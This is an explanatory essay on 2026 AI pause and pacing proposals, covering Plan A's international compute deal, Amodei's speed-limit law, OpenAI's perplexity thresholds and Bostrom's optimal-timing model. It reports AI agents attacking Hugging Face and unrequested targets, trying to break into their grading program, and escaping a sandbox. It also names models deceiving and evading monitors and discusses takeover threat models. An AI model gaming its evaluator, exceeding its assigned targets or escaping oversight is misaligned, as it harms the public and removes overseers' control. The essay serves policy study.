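When Rodriguez interviewed him in July, Kokotajlo's median forecast was that AI research would be fully automated at the end of 2028, before the scenario's deal with China. The group shortened its forecasts in November and now expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027.

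The scenario's agreement begins about a year before AI automates coding. *Additional research for Plan A* says this timing would work well and an earlier start would be better. Starting after that point would make covert projects much more dangerous. If the November forecast is right, an agreement in 2029 would be too late by the paper's standard. The delay might be hard to make up, since Astral Codex Ten estimates that the monitoring equipment would take one to two years to develop.

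The group has responded by calling for earlier action. Kokotajlo now wants the United States to regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Kokotajlo argues that slowing the United States would slow China too, because Chinese developers largely build on American progress. Lifland went further on December 1 and called for an immediate pause.

Others think any such plan is premature. The writer Maxwell Tabarrok asked what a pause in 2023 could have taught anyone about making Claude Mythos, Anthropic's 2026 model, safe. Thomas Larsen, one of the plan's authors, replied that the plan is to scale quickly to the level of top human experts and pause only then. His reply is fair about the main pause but doesn't address the initial halt to training.

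### Whether it needs too much trust

The proposal is based on the assumption that each side will cheat if it can. Its main deterrent is "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction", under which China would build its new data centers in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, each within easy reach of the other's forces. If the deal collapses, the owner is supposed to destroy its chips before its rival can seize them.

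This threat matters a great deal because the plan creates a large compute overhang. Kokotajlo says a race that resumed after the deal could have ten or even a hundred times as much compute as before. The researcher Tom Davidson calls the extra chips "dry tinder". *Plan A by AI 2040* treats the overhang as less of a concern because researchers would also know more about alignment by then, but its author is unsure how to assess the threat of destruction.

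Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* (2026), disputes that the agreement avoids the need for trust, because each government would still have to rely on the other's declarations, on inspectors and monitoring hardware, and on its rival not using inspections to spy. Friedman notes that the group admits in its own assessment that many of the necessary systems do not exist and that some core work has not started. The group accepts that slow progress would make the plan riskier and more expensive, but still prefers it to the present race.

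Kokotajlo compares the arrangement to the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union, whose staffs coordinated constantly even as Soviet agents spied on the Manhattan Project. But those governments faced an enemy that was already attacking one of them and had declared war on the other. American and Chinese leaders would have to agree about a danger that many people still doubt. Some critics in Mowshowitz's survey think China would accept equality but not a permanent American lead, while the United States would insist on staying ahead. Plan A lets other countries catch up, which may make Chinese leaders more willing to accept it and American leaders less willing.

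### Whether halting chip production would be safer

The authors would prefer a complete shutdown, which they call Plan S, if they expected the deal to last and thought that more capable AI would add little to safety research. But they think even a well-run shutdown could plausibly collapse within about a decade, and then the race would resume.

A commenter on the announcement proposed that governments get around this problem by destroying many of the existing chips, the factories and the machines that print the most advanced chips. Rebuilding would take 10 to 20 years, long enough to revive a broken agreement. The commenter also trusted governments more to police factories than to police algorithms. Krueger's moratorium rests on a similar preference for controlling hardware.

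An author replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better. The main worry was a covert project with 100,000 chips, which would be far behind the open projects under Plan A but might take the lead if everyone else had given up their chips. The commenter answered that spies would probably find such a project and that most of its chips would wear out after about five years.

*Additional research for Plan A* allows for a compromise that would limit capability mainly by restricting compute instead of algorithms. The author thinks this compromise would be easier to enforce than the published plan. One contributor to the scenario estimates that heavily restricting the chip supply could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases, well beyond the decade Plan A aims for.

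## The case for slowing down without stopping

Plan A has several years of pacing between its two pauses, while Dario Amodei proposes pacing without the pauses. In his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he asks companies to spend longer aligning and safeguarding each model while training and technical progress continue, and he wants outside evaluators to confirm that they have done so. His second essay, published on November 30, outlines a law that would require this. On the same day, OpenAI's leaders proposed capability limits that companies could pass only after showing that their safeguards were good enough.

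### Why Amodei wants to slow down but not pause

In the second essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes companies can build it safely. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, which is partly a personal matter for him because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

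Amodei's estimate of the risk is as high as that of many supporters of a halt. He differs from them most clearly in believing that developers can change the odds of disaster. In his view, whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. In terms of the inequality behind the case for a halt, this means careful work lowers *p* while development continues, so a halt would have less risk left to remove.

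Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls this view the "operational excellence" theory of alignment and complains that Amodei asserts it without arguing for it. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But people can still correct those systems, and the dispute is about systems they could not correct. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible, but that leaves the decision to a company with strong reasons to keep going.

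Amodei called for a slower pace partly because of the sharp acceleration of mid-2026 and partly because OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By his account, a swarm of agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to break into the program grading them. The attack did minimal economic damage, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar misalignment could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He adds that milder incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

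Amodei also thinks researchers could make better use of extra time now than in 2023. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study these failures directly. He thinks alignment research could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gained even a year or two before models reached critical levels of capability.

This estimate is central to his case. Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence, and thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. If Lifland is right, a modest slowdown would leave the main problem unsolved when the dangerous models arrived.

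### The three steps of the first essay

Amodei starts with embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside an AI company with roughly an employee's access. They would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training methods as well as finished models. Amodei compares them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Without embedded evaluators, a company could announce a slowdown and secretly continue its work, since outsiders cannot see its research.

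Anthropic committed to this step alone, and in October it agreed to an assessment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes that the company publish how much of its AI research is done by AI systems, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how it divides its compute. Evaluators from several organizations would monitor these figures.

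The next step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei notes that some of this coordination would be legally difficult without government support. Competition law generally bars rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, even for a good reason.

Finally, the United States and other democracies would seek coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance. Amodei would keep export controls on chips in the meantime, so the United States would be asking China to cooperate on safety while trying to keep it behind. He says the steps need not happen strictly in order. Lifland reads the second essay as implying that a domestic slowdown could make the risk very small almost by itself, and he considers this one of their most important disagreements.

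### The five principles for legislation

By November, Amodei was ready to suggest what a federal law should contain:

1. **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess a new frontier model's alignment, monitoring and security risks each time they began to train one or to use one internally. They would also have to disclose serious incidents publicly.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or outside organizations that they license, would carry out mandatory tests.
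3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to accept them, as Anthropic has done.
4. **A speed limit.** A waiting period would delay the use of each new model to build better ones.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** The law would block companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved correspondingly.

Governments would learn more about what companies are doing from the assessments, tests and evaluators, but a company could comply with all of them and still move as fast as before. The speed limit and the capability thresholds would slow it down. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block internal training and use as well as commercial releases when a model poses an unacceptable risk.

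Lifland supports this power but thinks disputes over its use are unavoidable, since the science of assessing AI risks is still immature. He would prefer to cap the compute that companies may use for AI research. Inspectors can check a cap by counting chips, whereas Amodei's thresholds would require regulators to decide whether safety has improved enough to justify a given gain in capability. They would have to make that decision under pressure from a company with an expensive model waiting.

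Mowshowitz reports that Amodei wants federal law to set minimum standards in most areas and let states pass stricter ones. Companies that followed the law would still be liable for harm they caused by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with both provisions. They make the proposal less convenient for AI companies, which would generally find it easier to follow one national standard that also protected them from lawsuits.

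### What the waiting period forbids

Amodei wants a principled way to separate acceptable from unacceptable uses of AI to improve AI, and the waiting period would separate them by time. Until the period ended, a company could not use its new model for any capability research, so it would not have to judge whether a particular use was harmless or dangerous.

Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes that version's terms, which differ from the proposed law's in several ways.

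| | Proposed law | Anthropic's experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Perhaps 60 to 90 days at first | 14 days after training |
| Who can lengthen it | A qualified agency, substantially | Anthropic |
| Models covered | Frontier models with "significantly greater capabilities" | Each model that advances the frontier of capabilities |
| Forbidden use | Enhancing the capabilities of future frontier models | Research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models |

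Under this restriction, Anthropic promises only that it won't use the new model for capability research. During the 14 days, its researchers can keep developing the next model themselves or with help from older models. They can also test the new model or use it for alignment research. The quoted terms wouldn't stop Anthropic from selling the new model, so if it released the model at once, a customer could use it for capability research. The proposed law would close this gap if it covered everyone who used the model.

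A fixed wait slows the feedback between one generation of models and the next, and its effect grows as the time between generations shrinks. A fourteen-day wait hardly matters if new models arrive once a year, but it is nearly half the interval if they arrive every month. Even so, Lifland estimates that the resulting delays would be only weeks or months.

Regulators would need to define "significantly greater", because a company could train a series of slightly better models and maintain that none of them crossed the line. Regulators would also have to separate capability research from alignment research, and the two overlap. A model that finds errors in training code for an alignment experiment may also improve the code for the next frontier model. The research ban proposed by Scher and colleagues would be hard to enforce for a similar reason, and researchers would have far more at stake.

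Amodei says that even a limited delay keeps a new model from starting work on its successor immediately, and that Anthropic may lengthen the delay. Häggström, a mathematician, finds the offer absurdly small. After the first essay, he compared the AI race to driving at 90 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow to about 50. He now thinks 85 would have been a more accurate figure for Amodei's proposal, and he himself wants to stop the car.

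### The delayed training run

Anthropic has also postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei says the company wanted better alignment and better protection for the model's weights before starting pretraining, and that no incident prompted the decision.

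According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic will postpone the run further if its safety and security work has fallen short by January. The delay therefore has a planned end date and a condition, but Anthropic will itself judge whether it has met the condition.

The company has used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved over 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models) to safety projects. Customers can still use all of its current models. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post argued that such transfers made Anthropic's action more than a delay, because researchers who work on safety are no longer available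 to improve capabilities.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay might set Anthropic back that much commercially, but it slows AI by less, because other capability research continued and any better algorithms or training tasks developed in those weeks can still be used in January. Lifland expects the postponement to delay dangerous capabilities by less than the 14-day waiting period would if Anthropic kept to it throughout a period of rapid self-improvement.

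### OpenAI's evolving limits

Altman and Brockman want AI companies to agree on shared limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, instead of limits on how soon companies may use AI (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and as people became more capable. A company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

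Altman and Brockman tie the first threshold to whether people can still monitor what models do. They write that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. If they mean this literally, their proposal could require a longer stop than Amodei's waiting period, which ends unless an agency extends it. Under their proposal, a company that reached a capability limit without adequate safeguards could not advance until it had them. In a separate policy statement, OpenAI promises to support international standards for when development should slow or stop.

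How strict the plan would be depends on details it leaves open: where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, and what would happen to a company that did not. The education writer Stephen Downes described OpenAI's two principles as a "fancy" way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh on the idea, but if companies set the thresholds and judge their own safeguards, they could always find a reason to continue.

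In September, OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models after an AI agent broke out of a sandbox, an isolated environment for running software. The company says this came "at a real competitive cost", and Altman and Brockman argue that shared rules are necessary so that cautious companies do not fall behind.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

A shared limit needs a shared measure of capability. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

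Suppose a model predicts three hidden words in a sentence, one at a time, and gives the correct words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product of these is 1/64, and its cube root is 1/4, which is the typical probability the model gave the correct word. The model's perplexity is the inverse of this, 4, meaning that it is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among four equally likely words. A better model that gave each correct word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

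For *n* pieces of text with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the general formula is

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called log-perplexity or pretraining loss. With natural logarithms, a perplexity of 4 is a loss of about 1.39, and a perplexity of 2 is about 0.69. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists several of Pachocki's figures, which convert as follows if OpenAI also uses natural logarithms.

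| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct next piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% |

Modest improvements in prediction have accompanied very large changes in what models can do. Pachocki thinks pretraining produces most of a model's intelligence and that other techniques mainly harness it. A better algorithm lowers perplexity even if the training run is no larger, so perplexity can be used to track progress that a cap on compute would miss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers it a good candidate for tracking progress and thanks OpenAI for publishing figures that could help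 its competitors.

The same figures can be used to estimate how quickly companies might reach successive limits. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year. If the limits were 0.02 apart, a company would have taken about 11 months to get from one to the next at the earlier rate. At the recent rate, it would take about seven weeks, which is very little time to develop new safeguards and show that they work.

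### Kaplan's objections

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes OpenAI's data, publishes Anthropic's own loss curve and agrees that loss is an excellent research tool. But he does not think loss can serve as a limit on its own, mainly because it does not account for reinforcement learning.

Kaplan supports this by comparing OpenAI's own models, according to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. GPT-4o and o1, a later model trained to reason at length, have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of general capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137, compared with 149 for o3. A limit based on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 first and allowed o3, the more capable model. Pachocki himself acknowledges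 part of this problem, noting that step-by-step reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity.

Kaplan also thinks companies could easily evade the limit by changing how they train a model so that its loss looks worse but the model is no weaker. Even an honest company would have a reason to shift its effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning, which the limit would not cover and which Kaplan considers the riskier way to advance. Anthropic uses thousands of simulated tasks, called environments, for reinforcement learning, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

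A common number would also be hard to produce in practice. Faisal (2026) points out in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that the two companies measure loss on different data and in different units, so people can compare the shapes of their curves but not their heights. OpenAI's test data come from its own code, which it is unlikely to share with competitors. Companies would need a new shared set of texts and some way to keep it out of everyone's training data.

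These objections are strong against a limit based only on loss, but Pachocki proposed using loss together with other measurements. Kaplan would add the capability of the fully trained model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. He thinks these could work alongside Amodei's proposals. All three correspond much more closely to the dangers than loss does, but they are harder to measure, and a model that is good at evading monitors might also hide that ability during a test.

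### Agreement in principle and the companies' commercial stake

Altman supported pacing soon after Amodei's first essay. Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman backed safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, and added that pacing did not mean stopping innovation. Companies can agree to these measures without giving up anything specific. The disagreement between Pachocki and Kaplan over how to measure progress is an early sign of how hard a binding agreement would be to reach.

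In Congress, Sanders and Casar took the executives' warnings as a reason to go much further and introduced their ban the same month. The White House preferred to let companies police themselves, though Amodei notes that its accord with the industry recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators. He also acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has led to accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. A wealthy company can afford auditors and risk assessments more easily than a small competitor, and a slowdown that applied to everyone would help protect whoever was ahead. Amodei himself presents coordinated pacing as having the advantage that developers would not need to sacrifice their commercial position.

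Mowshowitz criticizes Anthropic for speeding up the AI race. Amodei's long-standing strategy is a "race to the top", in which Anthropic adopts good safety practices and competition for customers and talented employees pushes others to copy them. He admits that this works best when Anthropic is in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz thinks even the industry's best practices are badly inadequate, so he does not think better practices justify a faster race.

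Anthropic now also has public shareholders. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company joined the stock market on November 19 after raising $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record. According to The Straits Times, the shares had fallen below their offering price of $83 the week before Amodei's second essay, and they rose about 8%, to $98.85, on the morning of its release. One morning's trading is weak evidence of what investors think of pacing. But The Straits Times sees the gap between the 14 days that Anthropic adopted and the 60 to 90 that Amodei recommends for everyone as a sign of the pressure to keep up. A law would make Anthropic's competitors wait as well, so the company has a commercial reason to want one even if its concern about safety is sincere.

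## The case against pausing now

Amodei and OpenAI's leaders would keep developing AI but accept limits on its pace. Others oppose any general slowdown for now, arguing that delay leads to preventable deaths, that the danger is not close, or that a pause is the wrong tool. People often combine these arguments, but they rest on different assumptions. Delay leads to many preventable deaths only if superintelligence would otherwise arrive soon and transform medicine. If superintelligence is decades away, as some opponents of a pause believe, stopping for a few years postpones much less.

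### The cost of delay

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book did much to make the dangers of superintelligence widely known, now stresses the danger of going without it in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse aging. He compares building it to risky heart surgery on a patient who will die without the operation. The paper works out which launch date would give people alive today the longest expected lives. It leaves out future generations, and Bostrom says it does not by itself support any particular policy.

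Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence goes well, he assumes everyone's risk of dying falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. Suppose the only choice is between launching now and never launching, and the chance of disaster is *x*. Launching gives the longer expected life when

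(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below 97%. If success would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit falls to 33%.

Waiting is a third option, since researchers could make the launch safer in the meantime. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40) and *m*₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400). Let *p*₀ be the chance that a launch today would kill everyone, and let *g* be the share of the remaining risk that safety research removes each year. The corresponding continuous rate is *r* = −ln(1 − *g*). A person's expected remaining years, if the launch comes after *t* years, are

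*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*)) / *m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*)) / *m*₁.

The first term counts the years before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of living to see the launch by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best wait:

*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once.

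If the starting risk is 20% and safety research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, then *r* is 0.105, the expression in brackets is 0.0261/0.0243 = 1.074, and its logarithm is 0.071. Dividing by *r* gives a pause of 0.67 years, or about eight months. By then the risk has fallen only from 20% to 18.6%. With each further month of delay, people alive today lose more expected life to ordinary deaths than they gain from improved safety.

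*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists the best wait for many other combinations, including these:

| Share of risk removed each year | 5% starting risk | 20% starting risk | 50% starting risk | 80% starting risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
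| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A higher starting risk generally justifies a longer wait. The wait is longest when safety research progresses at a moderate rate, because waiting achieves almost nothing if progress is very slow, and researchers soon finish if it is very fast. Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25% chance of catastrophe covers more than human extinction, but it gives a sense of scale. If research removes 10% of the risk each year, the formula gives no wait for a 10% risk and a wait of 2.8 years for a 25% risk.

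### A short pause late in development

Bostrom expects a burst of progress in safety research once AGI exists, followed by diminishing returns. Until then, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once they have the real system, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research.

In one of Bostrom's scenarios, AGI arrives in five years, and researchers remove 5% of the remaining risk each year until then. The annual rate then jumps to 70% for about four months, drops to 25% for a year, and falls to 5% and finally 2%. If the risk today is 20%, the best pause once AGI exists lasts about nine months. If it is 50%, the best pause lasts 1.3 years, when the period of fast progress ends. If developers could also choose when AGI arrived, the 20% case would favor what Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which here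 means reaching AGI immediately and then pausing for 1.3 years.

Bostrom also adds imperfect safety tests, which a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk. In the five-year scenario, launching or waiting according to the results raises the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In some other scenarios, good results lead to an earlier launch. He concludes that a policy that responds to evidence can do things that no fixed delay can.

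These arguments count against pausing early, but they may not count against pausing now. OpenAI's president has said that Astra may be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If that is the point at which safety research speeds up, Bostrom's scenarios with no time left before AGI apply, and with a 20% risk they favor a pause of 1.3 years. By AGI, Bostrom means a system that is ready to transform the world once people let it, and Astra may fall well short of that. Still, anyone who uses his paper in 2026 to oppose any pause would have to show that the late stage has not begun.

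### What the calculation leaves out

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* rests on counting only people who are alive today, and many readers object to that choice. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, one critic expected people to quote it in support of acceleration, even though its calculation assumes away almost every moral and practical problem. Bostrom replied that he would not defend this narrow viewpoint as correct, but that it could form part of a better view. In 2003 he had shown that, if future people count, very long delays can be worthwhile when they lower the risk of extinction.

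Giving future people even a little weight changes the answer, because people alive now lose little by waiting. In the 20% example, launching at once gives each person an expected 1,120 years. Waiting five years lowers that by about 26 years, or 2.3%, and cuts the risk of extinction from 20% to 12%. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) takes humanity's survival as the goal and weighs AI against other threats to it. Binder was surprised to find that accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational, but a few percent is far below 18.6%.

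The formula also exaggerates how many people die during a short wait. A constant death rate of 1/40 means that 2.5% of people, about 200 million, die each year. The real number, at 170,000 a day, is 62 million, or 0.78%, because most people alive today are fairly young and will die decades from now. This assumption strongly affects the result, as do several of Bostrom's others. The first four rows below are his results for a 20% starting risk and 10% yearly progress, and the others come from putting different numbers or a different goal into his model.

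| Assumption changed | Best wait |
|---|---|
| No change | 8.1 months |
| Future years count for 3% less with each year of distance | 2.6 years |
| Same discount, and life after success is twice as good | Launch at once |
| Same discount and quality, and people dislike gambling with their lives | 1.1 years |
| Success raises life expectancy to only 60 years | 11 years |
| People die at today's actual rate | About 11 years |
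| Only humanity's survival counts, and other dangers carry a 0.1% yearly risk of ending it | 29 years |

The wait would be somewhat shorter than the 11 years calculated from today's death rate, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. It would still be many times longer than eight months.

Bostrom also assumes the rate of safety progress instead of estimating it. With a 50% starting risk, his table recommends launching at once if researchers remove 1% of the risk annually, and waiting more than nine years if they remove 10%. Opponents and supporters of a pause disagree about this rate. If Scher and colleagues are right that alignment research is making little headway, Bostrom's method can favor launching soon at a 50% risk because everyone alive would eventually die anyway, and few people would accept that as a reason to risk the lives of everyone's children.

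Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the apparent support for acceleration in Bostrom's paper abhorrent. Bostrom argues that older people should generally prefer an earlier launch because they have less time to wait. Häggström is 58, but he worries that AI may kill him before he turns 65.

Pausing AI could also delay cures for aging and disease. At today's death rate, each year without those cures means about as many expected deaths as a 0.8-percentage-point risk of extinction. A one-year pause that lowered the risk by less than that would leave people alive today worse off on balance. Fewer people would die during a pause if existing models led to better medicine in the meantime. Bostrom accepts that this would justify waiting longer, but he doubts it would happen quickly because new treatments need long trials.

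### Whether the danger is near

Some opponents of a pause think superintelligence is too distant to justify one. In September 2026, the writer Cal Newport argued in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot build it and that many key inventions are still missing. Nicholas Decker, an economics blogger, takes AI more seriously. In *Three Points About AI Safety* (November 2, 2026), he calls the present the most important of all times but sees "no realistic path" to AI killing everyone for at least three years.

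Decker argues that an AI that wiped out humanity could not survive for long, because there are far too few robots to run the world without people. He thinks a sudden explosion in capabilities is unlikely because each new generation of models has needed exponentially more compute. He adds that a hostile AI would have to pursue its plan for a long time without other AI systems detecting it. He sees two remaining dangers, hacking that convinces great powers they are at war and people using AI to make biological weapons, but expects neither soon. He accepts that AI is "astonishingly effective at hacking" and has probably already contributed to billions of dollars in damage, but he calls this a mess and not the end of civilization.

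Decker therefore wants safety-conscious companies to save their lead until they need it. In 2019, OpenAI held back GPT-2 for fear of misuse. Decker thinks that decision looks silly now and that a pause over today's models will look silly too. Mechanize, a company recruiting software engineers, sponsored his post as advertising, though he says his views are independent.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more general case against treating superintelligence as imminent. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they describe AI as a transformative technology like electricity or the internet, not as something like a new species. They add in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

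Narayanan defended this view in a July 2026 lecture, but according to *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), it holds only if there is no discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. Two months later, Anthropic published a chart showing how much of its research was being done by AI systems, and some readers took it as a sign that superintelligence was close. Narayanan replied in a Substack note that they were skipping several steps. He distinguished between handing tasks to AI, automating those tasks, automating a whole process, faster progress, recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion.

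His main evidence comes from software. Many teams now have AI write nearly all their code, but they still need people, and they release products only moderately faster. He expects AI research to go the same way. AI can do the tasks that people can specify, but people remain responsible for the vaguer work between tasks. This bottleneck also helps them stay in control.

Data from inside AI companies give this view some support. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts of how long a task AI can finish, measured by the time a person would need, with figures from OpenAI and Google about their own work. For an 80% success rate, an extrapolation from benchmarks gave 26.7 hours in September, 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Real work is messier than benchmark tasks, and Naam infers that forecasts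 of imminent superintelligence rest on inflated numbers. However, he has much less data from Anthropic, and he discusses the objections that Anthropic may be far ahead and that some of the tasks may have been impossible.

Three days after Decker's post, METR published an assessment of Anthropic that supports the opposite view. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) reports METR's estimate that the company is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI causes perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Naam complains that Anthropic made METR redact its most compelling evidence.

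If METR is right, AI has already reached the faster-progress step in Narayanan's list, and only the two remaining steps are still in dispute. Doubling the pace of research with people still involved is not the same as AI improving itself without them. But it weakens the comparison with software teams, because METR estimated progress itself rather than how busy the researchers were.

The mathematical results of 2026 also changed some skeptics' minds. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to expect superintelligence to take most of a decade. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he writes that AI's advances in areas where computers can check answers persuaded him that AI may match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, or even months. He now expects superintelligence by 2030. Computers can also check much of AI research, but not the choice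 of what to study, and the work Narayanan expects to remain for humans consists mostly of such choices.

Decker's argument about robots is good evidence against extinction in the very near future, but an AI could take control without killing the people who maintain its machines. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who helped develop the standard method of training AI on human feedback, thinks a takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months and has called for a pause. On compute, Decker also overlooks how quickly better algorithms reduce the amount a given capability requires. And three years would be barely enough time to develop the monitoring equipment that an agreement needs.

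### Whether a pause is the wrong tool

Someone could believe that the danger is urgent and still oppose a pause, because enforcing it would do harm. Bostrom lists many ways this could happen. A pause with an exemption for national security would move AI work into the military, with less public oversight and more risk that a small group uses AI to seize power. Enforcing a strict pause might require a system of control that remains after it is no longer needed. A badly designed law might keep companies busy with paperwork without reducing the real risks.

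He considers a pause by a single leading company the least harmful kind, since it needs no enforcement and ends when a competitor catches up. He also thinks a government moratorium is less likely to become permanent if officials adopt it for practical reasons than if it grows out of a mass movement against AI.

Supporters of a pause can answer that AI may concentrate power even more if development continues. Governments have also restricted nuclear material and chemical weapons for decades without creating a worldwide tyranny. The military exemption is a more serious problem, because a country that stopped its companies but not its army would leave the most dangerous uses in place. This problem affects a national pause more than an international one with inspections.

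Whether a pause protects the leading companies depends on how governments design it. A limit on training lets followers catch up with the leaders, which is a goal of Plan A, while charters like those in the Sanders–Casar bill favor companies that can easily afford to comply. But not all opponents of a pause object to powerful companies. Decker, for example, wants safety-minded companies to keep some market power so that they can afford costly precautions.

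*The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) criticizes technology leaders for presenting superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep everyone safe from it. In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (2026), Amber Sinha, a contributing editor at Tech Policy Press, argues that talk of rogue superintelligent minds misdirects public concern and hinders effective regulation. By Sinha's count, such fears have dominated the debate at least once a year since the 2023 open letter.

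These criticisms suggest regulating what companies and their customers do with AI instead of stopping its development. Legislators have limited time, and a long fight over a moratorium could crowd out rules on problems like fraud or unfair hiring. But rules on uses cannot deal with every danger. OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face, not a customer who had misused a product. A law that covered only products would also miss companies' internal use of AI to build better AI.

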